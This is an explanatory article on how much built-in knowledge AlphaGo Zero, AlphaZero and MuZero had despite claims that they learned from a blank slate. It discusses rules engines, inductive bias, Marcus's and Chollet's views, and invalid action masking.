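# Built-in knowledge in AI systems said to learn from scratch

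## AlphaGo Zero and the claim of learning from a blank slate

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, announced it in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in the journal *Nature*, reported that the program started "tabula rasa" (Latin for "blank slate") and beat the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The phrase can mean that an AI system began with no knowledge of its task, or that it began with none beyond the rules. People have made both claims about AlphaGo Zero.

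The claim matters well beyond Go. As Silver and colleagues pointed out, records of human expertise are often expensive, unreliable or missing, and a system that copies experts may never surpass them. A method that doesn't need these records could in principle work where there are no experts to copy. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) named protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as candidates. How far the Go result supports these wider uses depends on what was built into the program before its first game.

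### Go and the first AlphaGo

Go comes from China and is more than 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. A player who fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the game is hard to play well. A player typically has about 200 moves to choose from, compared with about 20 in chess, according to the BBC's *Google DeepMind*, and it can be very hard to tell who is ahead. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the board has 10 to the power of 170 possible configurations, so no computer can work through them all.

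DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its designers first trained it to imitate moves from human games, 100,000 of them by top amateurs according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), before having it play against itself. They also handcrafted some of the features used to describe each position, and had the program judge positions partly by "rollouts", fast simulated games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, handcrafted features or rollouts.

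### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network takes in numbers that describe a Go position and turns them into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to some target. Before training, the designers set the weights at random, so the network's first outputs favour good moves no more than bad ones. These random weights are the part of AlphaGo Zero that comes closest to a blank slate.

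The targets come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here the reward is +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it, with nothing in between, and it does not show which moves mattered. The program plays against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play yields as many games as the computers have time for, against an opponent that improves as the learner does.

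Each turn of the loop begins with a position, which the network converts into two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and its recent history, and θ stands for the weights. The output p is a list of move probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

Before choosing a move, the program runs a look-ahead procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, instead of playing straight from p. The search explores 1,600 continuations from the current position in about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that have a high probability in p, have been tried little, or have led to good positions so far. At each new position, the network estimates who will win, and the search adds this estimate to the average for each move that led there. Moves whose averages stay high receive more visits. Each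 move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a second list, π. If the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 5%, but A turns out to lose a group of stones a few moves later, the search shifts its visits to B, and π may give B a much higher probability than A. Silver and colleagues found that π usually selects much stronger moves than p does.

The program then chooses a move, drawing at random from π for the first 30 moves of a game, for variety, and afterward playing the move the search visited most. The same network plays both sides. A game ends when both players pass, when one side's prospects fall below a threshold for resigning, or when it reaches 722 moves. Code then scores the final position by the rules and records the winner, z, as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.

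Every position in the game now comes with a search result π and an outcome z, and these are the targets for training. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the winner. An estimate of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.16 if the player won and 2.56 if the player lost. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search probabilities π, so in the example above it would push the network towards move B. The last term discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from just memorising its training games.

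The new weights improve the network's first guesses, which makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets. After every 1,000 training steps in the original set-up, the latest version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version then generated the next 25,000 games.

At the start of training, the network's move probabilities p and value estimate v are noise, and a search that averages noise produces more noise. The process is connected to Go through the code that determines which position follows from each move and who has won a finished game. All the skill the network later shows has to come from that code, through a great many games.

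### Results in Go, chess and shogi

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program focused on capturing stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Ladders, which are long capturing sequences, are among the first things human players learn, but the program learned them very late.

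After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while its opponent used 48. The score does not isolate the effect of learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a newer and better network design.

Silver and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, training a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. This network picked the move a professional had actually played in 54.3% of test positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design, learning algorithm and search but added human games and handcrafted features, had beaten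 top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training and 29 million self-play games, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. These results are good evidence that a Go program can do without human game records and can end up stronger without them.

DeepMind soon extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) later reported that the program won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

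The training times reported in hours depended on a very large amount of hardware. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 TPUs generated the games, and the nine-hour chess run used 44 million of them. The full training for Go in the 2018 account, however, took about 13 days. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each.

### What the designers supplied

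The *Nature* paper has an unusually frank section headed "Domain Knowledge", in which Silver and colleagues list four items of knowledge that AlphaGo Zero uses "explicitly or implicitly". Someone would have to replace these items before the program could learn a different game of the same type.

1. **The rules.** The program has perfect knowledge of them. Code supplies the legal moves in every position, computes the positions that the search looks ahead to, and scores games that reach the end.
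2. **A scoring convention.** Human players usually stop once the borders between their territories are settled, and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ways of scoring rely on this. If a game stops earlier, the score may not be well defined. The designers therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a mechanical convention that gives any final position a result, for training and search, and kept Chinese rules for the matches. This looks like a detail, but nearly random players are just the ones likely to stop at a strange moment, and without a definite result there is no reward to learn from.
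3. **A grid-shaped input.** The network receives the position as a 19 × 19 image with 17 layers. Eight layers mark the current player's stones now and over the previous seven moves, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows whose turn it is. The structure of the network matches the grid, so the network need not discover which points are neighbours.
4. **The symmetries of the board.** A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection, which gives eight equivalent views of it. The designers used these views to multiply the training data, and the search turned or flipped positions at random before the network evaluated them. They also always presented the board from the side of the player to move, because the rules treat the colours alike apart from the points that White receives for going second.

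"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" states that AlphaGo Zero uses no domain knowledge beyond these points. The developers even left out a restriction used in all earlier Go programs, which stopped a program from filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Filling them in is usually disastrous, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn not to do it.

However, the list depends on how domain knowledge is defined. If it is what one would have to replace in order to switch games, the list excludes anything that works equally well for another board game. That rules out the look-ahead search, although the network rated some 2,000 Elo points lower without it (a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%). It also rules out the network design, which came from image recognition. The search settings are harder to classify. The designers tuned them automatically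 to get the best play out of a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. The three days of training do not include that preliminary run. These choices are not knowledge of Go in the way that a proverb about corner openings is, but people made all of them and settled some by trying them out on Go.

AlphaZero showed that part of the list was unnecessary. Chess and shogi lack the symmetries of Go, so Silver and colleagues stopped using symmetry, even for Go, and they used almost the same search settings in all three games. But they still gave the system perfect knowledge of the rules, and they added other knowledge about the games. The input now recorded whether castling was still legal and how often a position had occurred, and the output represented how each piece moves. They used the typical number of legal moves in each game to scale the random noise that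 makes the search try unusual moves, and typical game lengths to decide when to cut off a chess or shogi game as a draw.

### Disclosure and retelling

The designers described all the supplied parts in their own papers, but titles, abstracts and retellings leave out some or all of them. The title of the *Nature* paper describes mastery "without Human Knowledge". Its abstract says the program used no domain knowledge "beyond game rules", but leaves out the scoring convention, the grid and the symmetries. The announcement by Silver and Hassabis describes a neural network "that knows nothing about the game of Go" and does not mention the rules. That description is correct for a network with random weights, but the program also includes the search and the code for the rules.

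Journalists mostly mentioned that the program was given the rules of Go. Quanta Magazine called it "a blank slate, knowing only the rules of Go". The Guardian, in a story that the South China Morning Post republished, also mentioned the rules, but reasoned that a program which starts as a blank slate and teaches itself is now ready for many practical problems outside games. That argument depends on the program having really started as a blank slate, which some doubted from the start. In WGBH's *Computer Learns to Play Go at Superhuman Levels Without Human Knowledge* (2017), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that prior knowledge had gone into the algorithm itself, while DeepMind maintained that "nothing in the AlphaGo Zero algorithm is specific to the game of Go".

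The short versions of the claim are still in use. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that AlphaZero began with no prior knowledge "other than the rules of the game". Technical writers sometimes omit that exception. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) introduces AlphaZero as "a zero-knowledge learning method", and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as "truly learning from scratch". *WallZero* (2026), a paper on another board game, describes AlphaZero as learning "without domain-specific knowledge", but its next paragraph cites research in which game-specific input features sped up training in Go. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, states that AlphaZero "still required known environment rules" and a game engine to compute the next position exactly.

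In DeepMind's comparisons, the program played no worse without human game records. Every version still had the rules, a way to score a finished game, a look-ahead search and a network suited to the board. A protein or a power grid does not come with a list of legal moves and an exact final score. It is therefore unclear what AlphaGo Zero's success implies about problems where designers cannot supply these parts.

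## What counts as built-in knowledge

DeepMind's researchers counted as domain knowledge only what they would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn another board game. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had objected to the blank-slate claim from the start, counts much more. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the abilities of any person, animal or machine as a function of four variables:

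cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for the algorithms the learner starts with, r for the formats it uses to represent things, k for the knowledge it starts with, and e for its experience. Marcus does not specify f, so the formula works as a checklist but can't be used to calculate anything. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, for example a single operation that adjusts weights in response to rewards. Experience would have to supply everything else, which is roughly what the philosopher John Locke believed about people when he compared the mind to white paper.

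### Marcus's case against the blank slate

Marcus argues that none of a, r and k was zero in AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search, and no amount of self-play changed it. It consists of an algorithm together with a way of representing future positions as branches of a tree, so Marcus counts it under both a and r. The structure of the board and the rules go under r, because the program never had to work them out from images or from watching games. The procedure for rotating and reflecting positions contains a fact about Go as well as a method, and Marcus calls it a mixture of algorithm and knowledge. The network also had convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every point of the board. A network that has learned to recognise a shape in one corner can then recognise it elsewhere without learning it again. (Marcus refers to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero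 and AlphaZero together as "AlphaStar". DeepMind later gave that name to a different program, which plays the video game StarCraft.)

Marcus adds that most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well. One of them, Fan Hui, was a four-time European champion, and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo. This is weaker evidence than the tree search and the symmetries, because the team's expertise matters here only if some of it ended up in the program.

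Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with a program that DeepMind had built a few years earlier to play Atari video games. That program received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules, symmetries or tree search. Marcus considers it closer to a blank slate, presumes that it could not have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. The inference is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and not reported the failure.

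The Atari program also had a good deal built in. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) lists what designers usually did for programs of this kind: shrinking the screen to a grey 84 × 84 grid, making the program repeat each action a fixed number of times, and limiting every reward to a value between −1 and 1. Marcus leaves all of this out of his comparison, although he does complain that nearly every AI system contains innate machinery that its makers don't acknowledge as such, even the number of layers and the learning rate.

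### Why no learner starts from nothing

If even the learning rate counts, no system could count as learning from scratch, because a learner has to go beyond the examples it has seen, and the examples alone never determine how. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the name "bias" to any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, apart from its fit with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it. The usual term now is inductive bias. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) contain a stricter definition, in which a learner's inductive bias is a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the training data, its predictions follow logically.

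*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example, adapted here. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or odourless. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. A learner has tried the six kinds that are not both hot and bright, and none was tasty. What should it predict about the other two?

Learner A assumes that all bowls taste alike until it finds an exception, so it predicts that neither is tasty. Learner B treats each combination of temperature and colour as a separate case and assumes that a case is tasty until it finds otherwise, so it predicts that both are. Both learners fit the six examples perfectly, and they disagree about everything else. There are four ways the two remaining bowls could turn out:

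| Which of the two unseen bowls are tasty | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Only the odourless one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the reeking one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

A learner with no bias starts with all 256 ways of labelling the eight bowls and rejects only those that conflict with what it has tasted. Four labellings survive. For each unseen bowl, two of the four label it tasty and two do not, so the learner can report what it has already tasted but cannot predict the rest. This is Mitchell's argument for why learning needs bias. More data would not help, because the surviving labellings would still split evenly over any bowl the learner had not tried.

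The table also illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem, since A and B both have an average error of 1/2 over the four rows. David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Loosely, given any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen cases for the same number of possible truths. Cross-validation is a standard technique that tests several algorithms on data held back from training and picks the best. By Wolpert's count, it has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

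The result does not imply that all learning algorithms are equally good, and Wolpert explicitly denied that they are in practice. It depends on giving every possible truth the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything. In the oatmeal example, treating the four rows as equally likely means assuming that six bowls carry no information about the seventh. They see no reason to grant that assumption, and defend the weaker claim that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. If both bowls are tasty, for example, learner A does badly and B does well.

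The weaker claim is enough to rule out a literal blank slate. Even a network with random weights favours some generalisations over others. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's observation that neural networks assume continuity, meaning roughly that small changes in the input should produce small changes in the output. Other kinds of learners make other assumptions.

No system starts with nothing, so the useful questions are how much the designers supplied and how specific it was to the task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses for the problem, and that the bias comes from the model. Similarly, DeepMind used one AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but gave it different rules and a different input format for each. The algorithm could therefore be general even though each trained player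 depended on knowledge specific to its game.

### Measuring information, or looking only at content

Marcus's formula doesn't help much with "how much", because a, r and k have no units and the categories overlap. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a measure. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates what a system has before training (its priors) from what it takes in during training (its experience). Chollet's worry is that designers can "buy" any level of skill with enough of either, so that skill alone reveals little about how well a system learns. The definition of priors uses the length of computer programs:

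P = (H(S) − H(S | I)) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that performs the task to some required standard, and H(S) is its length. I is the system before training, and H(S | I) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given I. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the untrained system takes only another 400 bits. Then P is 0.6, and the system started with 60% of the solution. A large store of irrelevant facts would hardly change P, because it would not shorten the program still needed to produce S. Chollet similarly defines experience as the relevant new information the system receives at each step. He takes intelligence to be, roughly, the skill and generalisation a system achieves relative to its priors and experience combined.

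Nobody can compute H exactly, so P is an ideal that can't be measured exactly in a real system. It also gives a surprising result for board games. In principle, a very short program can play perfect Go, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to try every continuation to the end. No computer could ever finish running it, but P depends on the length of programs, not their running time. AlphaGo Zero had the rules and a search procedure before its first game, so taken literally, it started with nearly all the information in the solution, and P is close to 1. That seems too harsh, because any program that contained the rules and a search would score about the same, including very weak ones. But the result is partly right, because the millions of self-play games contained no facts about Go that did not already follow from the rules. Training added a way to find good moves in a fraction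 of a second.

Chollet also distinguishes knowledge about the world from "meta-learning priors", which are assumptions about how to learn. He argues that a fair comparison between machines and people should control for the knowledge but not for the assumptions about learning, since those are what the comparison is meant to measure. He admits that the boundary is fluid. The brain's machinery for navigating a flat surface could count as either, and so could AlphaGo Zero's tree search, which produces the targets that the network learns from and also helps choose moves in a match.

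Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, draws the line differently. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he says a system learns from scratch if its outputs are no better than chance at first and become useful only through what it learns during its own lifetime. An empty flash drive meets this definition, and so does a neural network with random weights. The definition allows any amount of designed machinery. Byrnes writes that a brain region with 50,000 wildly different inborn learning algorithms would still qualify, and he insists that learning from scratch is not the same as being a blank slate.

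By this standard, Silver and Hassabis were justified in titling their 2017 announcement "AlphaGo Zero: Starting from scratch", at least as far as the network goes. But Byrnes applies the term to parts of a system. He thinks that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch and that the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. One of his examples is an imaginary bird that is born able to recognize a good song but not to sing one, and uses that ability to learn to sing by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero is rather like that bird, because its network had to learn how to win but the code that determined what counted as a win worked from the start.

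### A test by replacement

The AlphaGo Zero paper contains a more practical criterion than these definitions, none of which gives an engineer a procedure to apply to a particular system. AlphaGo Zero's designers used it to list the system's domain knowledge. In general terms, the procedure is to pick a second task, try to move the system to it, and write down everything that has to change.

The result depends on the second task. A program moved from Go to chess needs new rules and a new input format and must stop using symmetry, but it can keep the tree search and the convolutional layers. A move to poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, also affects the search. Marcus notes that the successful poker program DeepStack needed a different, though related, set of built-in structures. DeepMind's assurance in 2017 that nothing in the algorithm was specific to Go could therefore be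 correct for a move to chess without settling whether the algorithm would suit poker. Anyone who reports such a test should name both tasks.

Hessel and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included David Silver, in effect ran a test of this kind. They had two versions of a program that learned Atari games. One used the customary hand-chosen settings, such as repeating each action a fixed number of times and limiting the size of rewards. The other adjusted these settings itself as it learned. The team moved both versions, without further tuning, to 28 tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. The only changes they had to make were to remove the convolutional layers, because the new inputs were lists of measurements with no spatial layout, and to have the network's outputs describe a range of continuous movements instead of a choice among buttons.

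On a strict reading, only two things were specific to Atari, but the hand-chosen settings were too, even though they did not stop the program from running on the new tasks. The version with those settings did much worse on the new tasks than the version that adapted. The adaptive version also did better overall, though not on every task, than another program whose developers had tuned it for these tasks. The test therefore needs two lists, one of the parts that must change before the system runs at all, and one of the parts that must change before it runs well, which takes an experiment to draw up.

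### Three hard cases

The learning rate is the size of the steps in which training changes a network's weights. It is a single number, and a network can use the same number for any task, so it never appears on the first list. It may well belong on the second if the designers chose it because it had worked on the task in question. Hessel and colleagues warn that researchers often take over settings from earlier work without knowing how much data or time went into finding them. They chose their own learning rate from three values that they compared on Atari games. Picking one of three values takes at most 1.6 bits of information, which is almost nothing on Chollet's scale. But each comparison required training a program, so a built-in part that contains very little information can still result from a great deal of experience.

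Chollet's concept of "developer-aware generalization" treats the developer as part of the system, so a situation counts as new only if neither the AI nor its developer has met it before. Any run the developers used for tuning therefore counts as experience, including AlphaGo Zero's preliminary run.

Convolution carries over from Go to chess but did not carry over from Atari to the control tasks, so it is knowledge about grids and images rather than about any one game. Byrnes's definition permits it as part of the network's design, while Marcus counts it as innate. According to Marcus, Yann LeCun's 1989 work on convolution started from the premise that networks generalise well to real problems only if designers build in some knowledge of the task. In a 2017 debate with Marcus, however, LeCun maintained that none of ten proposed items needed to be innate in an AI system. One of the ten was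 translational invariance, the ability to recognise a thing wherever it appears, which convolution supplies.

The most awkward case is a universal programming language, one that can express any program. A system might learn by trying programs in such a language, shortest first, until one fits the examples. Nobody would have to replace the language for a new task, so the first list is empty. Yet the language strongly affects what the system learns. If it has a one-word command for rotating a grid, the system will try rotations early. Without that command, a rotation might take 50 more bits, and because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, the system might never reach it.

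Chollet's measure has the same weakness, because the length of a program depends on the language. He correctly notes that changing the language alters lengths by no more than a constant, but the constant can be large. For example, a universal language could include a single command for playing strong Go, which would make the shortest solution tiny. A language that can express any program can therefore still be heavily biased towards particular tasks. The replacement test can detect this bias only through its second list, by showing that the system learns some new tasks far more slowly than others.

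### Is evolution a form of learning?

People are also born with built-in machinery. Marcus cites evidence that newborns can tell speech from similar sounds, and that fetuses late in pregnancy respond differently to upright and inverted face-like patterns. A common reply is that evolution is a kind of learning over a longer time. If so, human priors also came from experience, though not the individual's own, and a long enough training run might give a machine comparable priors.

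Marcus calls the reply that evolution is a form of learning one of the weakest he has heard. If "learning" includes evolution, it covers both what Locke meant and everything his opponents meant, so the word no longer distinguishes their positions. By that standard, rock formations could also count as products of learning. In his view, evolution is a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge, not an alternative to prior knowledge.

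Knowledge seems to count as built in if it is already present at a chosen starting point, such as birth for a child or the first training step for a program, however it got there. But its origin does have some bearing on comparisons of learning speed. Counting only a child's few years of experience leaves out the evolutionary history that made those years sufficient, and counting only AlphaGo Zero's three days of training leaves out decades of research on computer Go. A comparison that includes this history for one should include it for the other.

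Chollet argues that evolution could have supplied very little built-in knowledge, because it can write into DNA only what affects survival and reproduction, and only facts about the environment that stay the same for long enough. He concludes that people are unlikely to have much inborn knowledge that is specific to humans, and that most of what they do have is ancient and shared with other species. This older knowledge includes a basic grasp of objects, small numbers and space, but nothing about Go.

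Researchers could also try to copy evolution and have a program search for good learning machinery instead of designing it by hand. That would reduce what people supply directly, but the search would also be a learner, so Mitchell's argument applies to it too. Somebody would still have to decide which designs it could try, how it varied them and what counted as success.

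## Game rules, legal moves and simulators

AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go before its first game, built in as a rules engine, hand-written code that applies them instantly and without mistakes. A person can learn the rules from a page of text, but must then work out unaided what each move would lead to. The engine is therefore a much bigger advantage than knowing the rules, and later experiments tested how much of this advantage a program can do without.

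### The jobs of a rules engine

A rules engine for a board game does five separate jobs:

- It lists the legal moves in a position.
- It computes the position that follows from a move, including any captures.
- It detects the end of the game.
- It scores the final position.
- It lets a program copy a position, try out a line of play and go back, as often as it likes and at almost no cost.

A simulator does similar work for a robot or a video game, using equations of motion or game code in place of the rules of Go. It also lets the system return to an earlier state, which is easy to overlook because it isn't in any rulebook. A player in a real match can't take back a move, and a robot that drops a glass can't undo the drop.

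AlphaGo Zero's tree search relies on a game engine that applies the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues built the search tree with branches only for legal moves. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position to one the search has not yet examined. The engine computes that position, and the network evaluates it. If the line reaches the end of the game, the engine's exact score replaces the network's estimate. Outside the search, the engine carries out the moves the program plays and scores the games that reach the end.

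The designers also had to decide how to end and score a game. Two nearly random players may go on for a very long time before both pass, so the designers capped games at 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. The board may still be full of unsettled fights then, but Tromp–Taylor scoring can give a result anyway because it treats every stone left on the board as alive. A player's score is the number of their stones plus the empty points that connect only to those stones.

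The program also resigned games that looked lost, to save computing time. In those games, its own estimate determined the result instead of the engine's score. As a check, the designers had it play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned.

### How many simulations the engine supported

A rough calculation for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run gives the scale of this help. If an average game lasted 200 moves, which is an assumption, the total is:

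4,900,000 games × 200 moves per game × 1,600 simulations per move ≈ 1.6 trillion simulations

If games averaged 150 moves, AlphaGo Zero's self-play would have taken about 1.2 trillion simulations, and at 250 moves about 2 trillion. The games that compared new versions of the network with the best one so far would add roughly 6%. AlphaZero used only 800 simulations per move, but it played 21 million games of Go, which makes about 3.4 trillion simulations at 200 moves per game.

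The commonly quoted figure of 4.9 million games leaves out most of what the engine did. The program played about 980 million moves, and for each one the engine also supported 1,600 simulations of moves the program might have played. A simulation usually adds one new position to the tree rather than playing out a whole game, and the network, not the engine, usually evaluates that position. Someone with a real board and no engine could eventually have collected the 980 million moves, but would have had to work through the simulated moves in their head.

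### Blocking illegal moves in advance

How much a list of legal moves helps a system depends on how many of its possible outputs are illegal. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for every move it can represent, and usually only a few dozen of those moves are legal. Silver and colleagues set the probabilities of all the illegal moves to zero and rescaled the others. In Go, about 200 of the 362 outputs are legal in a typical position, so even random choices would often be legal.

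This technique is called invalid action masking. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, note that earlier papers on game-playing systems treated it as a minor detail, usually giving it only a few sentences. One of those systems played the video game Dota 2, where the full list of actions has 1,837,080 entries.

Their paper explains the mechanism with a small example. A network gives each of four actions a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are equal, each action has a probability of 25%. Suppose the third action is illegal. The program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, which pushes its probability to practically zero and raises the others to 33%. Now suppose the program picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. Training then pushes the four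 scores in these directions:

Without the mask: (+0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

With the mask: (+0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is still a correct training signal for the player that uses the mask. Training doesn't directly change the network's own score for an illegal action, because its gradient is zero. The network is therefore not directly trained to recognize the action as illegal, which is unnecessary as long as the mask is in place.

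Huang and Ontañón then tested masking in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The program had to order a worker to gather resources and carry them to a base, and it scored one point for each pick-up and each delivery. An order has eight parts, including which square's unit should act, what it should do and which square it should attack. They count over 2 million different orders on a 4 × 4 map and about 3 billion on a 24 × 24 map. Usually only two units could take orders, so a random choice of square found one of them one time in eight on the small map and one time in 288 on the large one.

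One group of programs had a mask that blocked invalid choices in the two parts of each order that name a square. Another group could give any order, but lost between 0 and 1 point for each invalid order. Each program trained for 500,000 steps, and the scores are averages over four runs. A score of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map | Score with mask | Share of training needed to solve the task with mask | Best score with any penalty setting | Score when the mask is removed after training |
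|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 8.7% | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 11.1% | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 11.5% | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 18.4% | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and only if the designers chose the right size of penalty. On the 10 × 10 map, the masked programs earned their first point after about 250 steps, while the other programs took between about 8,000 and 17,000. A penalty of 1 point mostly taught the programs to avoid invalid orders without ever gathering anything. With no penalty on the largest map, nearly 198 of the 200 orders in a game went to squares with no unit that could act.

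The last column of the table shows that programs trained with a mask lost more than half their score on the two largest maps when they had to play without it. On the 24 × 24 map, they sent about 150 of their 200 orders to the wrong squares. Much of their skill had come from the mask, and the network had never learned it. Even so, these programs did far better than the penalised ones on every map except the smallest.

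The experiment covers one simple task with fairly short training, and some of the penalised programs might have succeeded with a longer run. Still, it is good evidence that having a list of legal actions can determine whether a program learns anything in the time available.

### MuZero

In 2019 DeepMind went further and took the rules engine out of the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which looks ahead with a model that it learns from its own games. The model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

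s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function, h, turns the program's observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward r. The prediction function, f, gives move probabilities p and a value estimate v, as AlphaZero's network did, but from a hidden state instead of a board.

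To look three moves ahead, the search applies h to the current position and then g once for each move. It applies f to each hidden state these steps produce. No code removes captured stones or tests whether the king is in check. If training has gone well, the value that f gives for the final hidden state is close to the value of the real position after those three moves.

Training uses recorded games. The program picks a position, feeds the model the next five actions from the record, and compares its predictions with what happened:

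l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here k runs from 0 to 5. The three terms in brackets penalise errors in predicting the actual reward u, the result z and the search's move probabilities π. In board games z is the final outcome, and the designers leave out the reward term because no move earns points before the end. In Atari games z combines the rewards of the next ten steps with an estimate of later rewards.

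This loss is close to AlphaGo Zero's, summed over several imagined steps. It does not require a hidden state to look like a board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct one. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

MuZero still needed a rules engine to play the games from which it learned. The table compares its use of the engine with AlphaZero's.

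| Job | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search | MuZero's training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Engine, at every position | Engine, at the current position only | Engine |
| Next position | Engine | Learned | Engine |
| End of the game | Engine | No check; the search can run past the end | Engine |
| Score | Engine, if a line reaches the end | Learned | Engine |
| Copies and resets | Copies of real positions | Copies of hidden states | A fresh start for each new game |

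AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move, which requires the game engine to compute hundreds of possible positions each time. MuZero only requires the engine to compute the position that follows the move it actually plays. This difference matters in settings where trying something out is slow or can't be undone. But the engine still determined what happened in every MuZero training game and who won.

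MuZero masks illegal moves at the current position but not deeper in the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this is enough because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. The mask keeps illegal moves out of those games, so MuZero learns what is legal from examples that the engine has already filtered.

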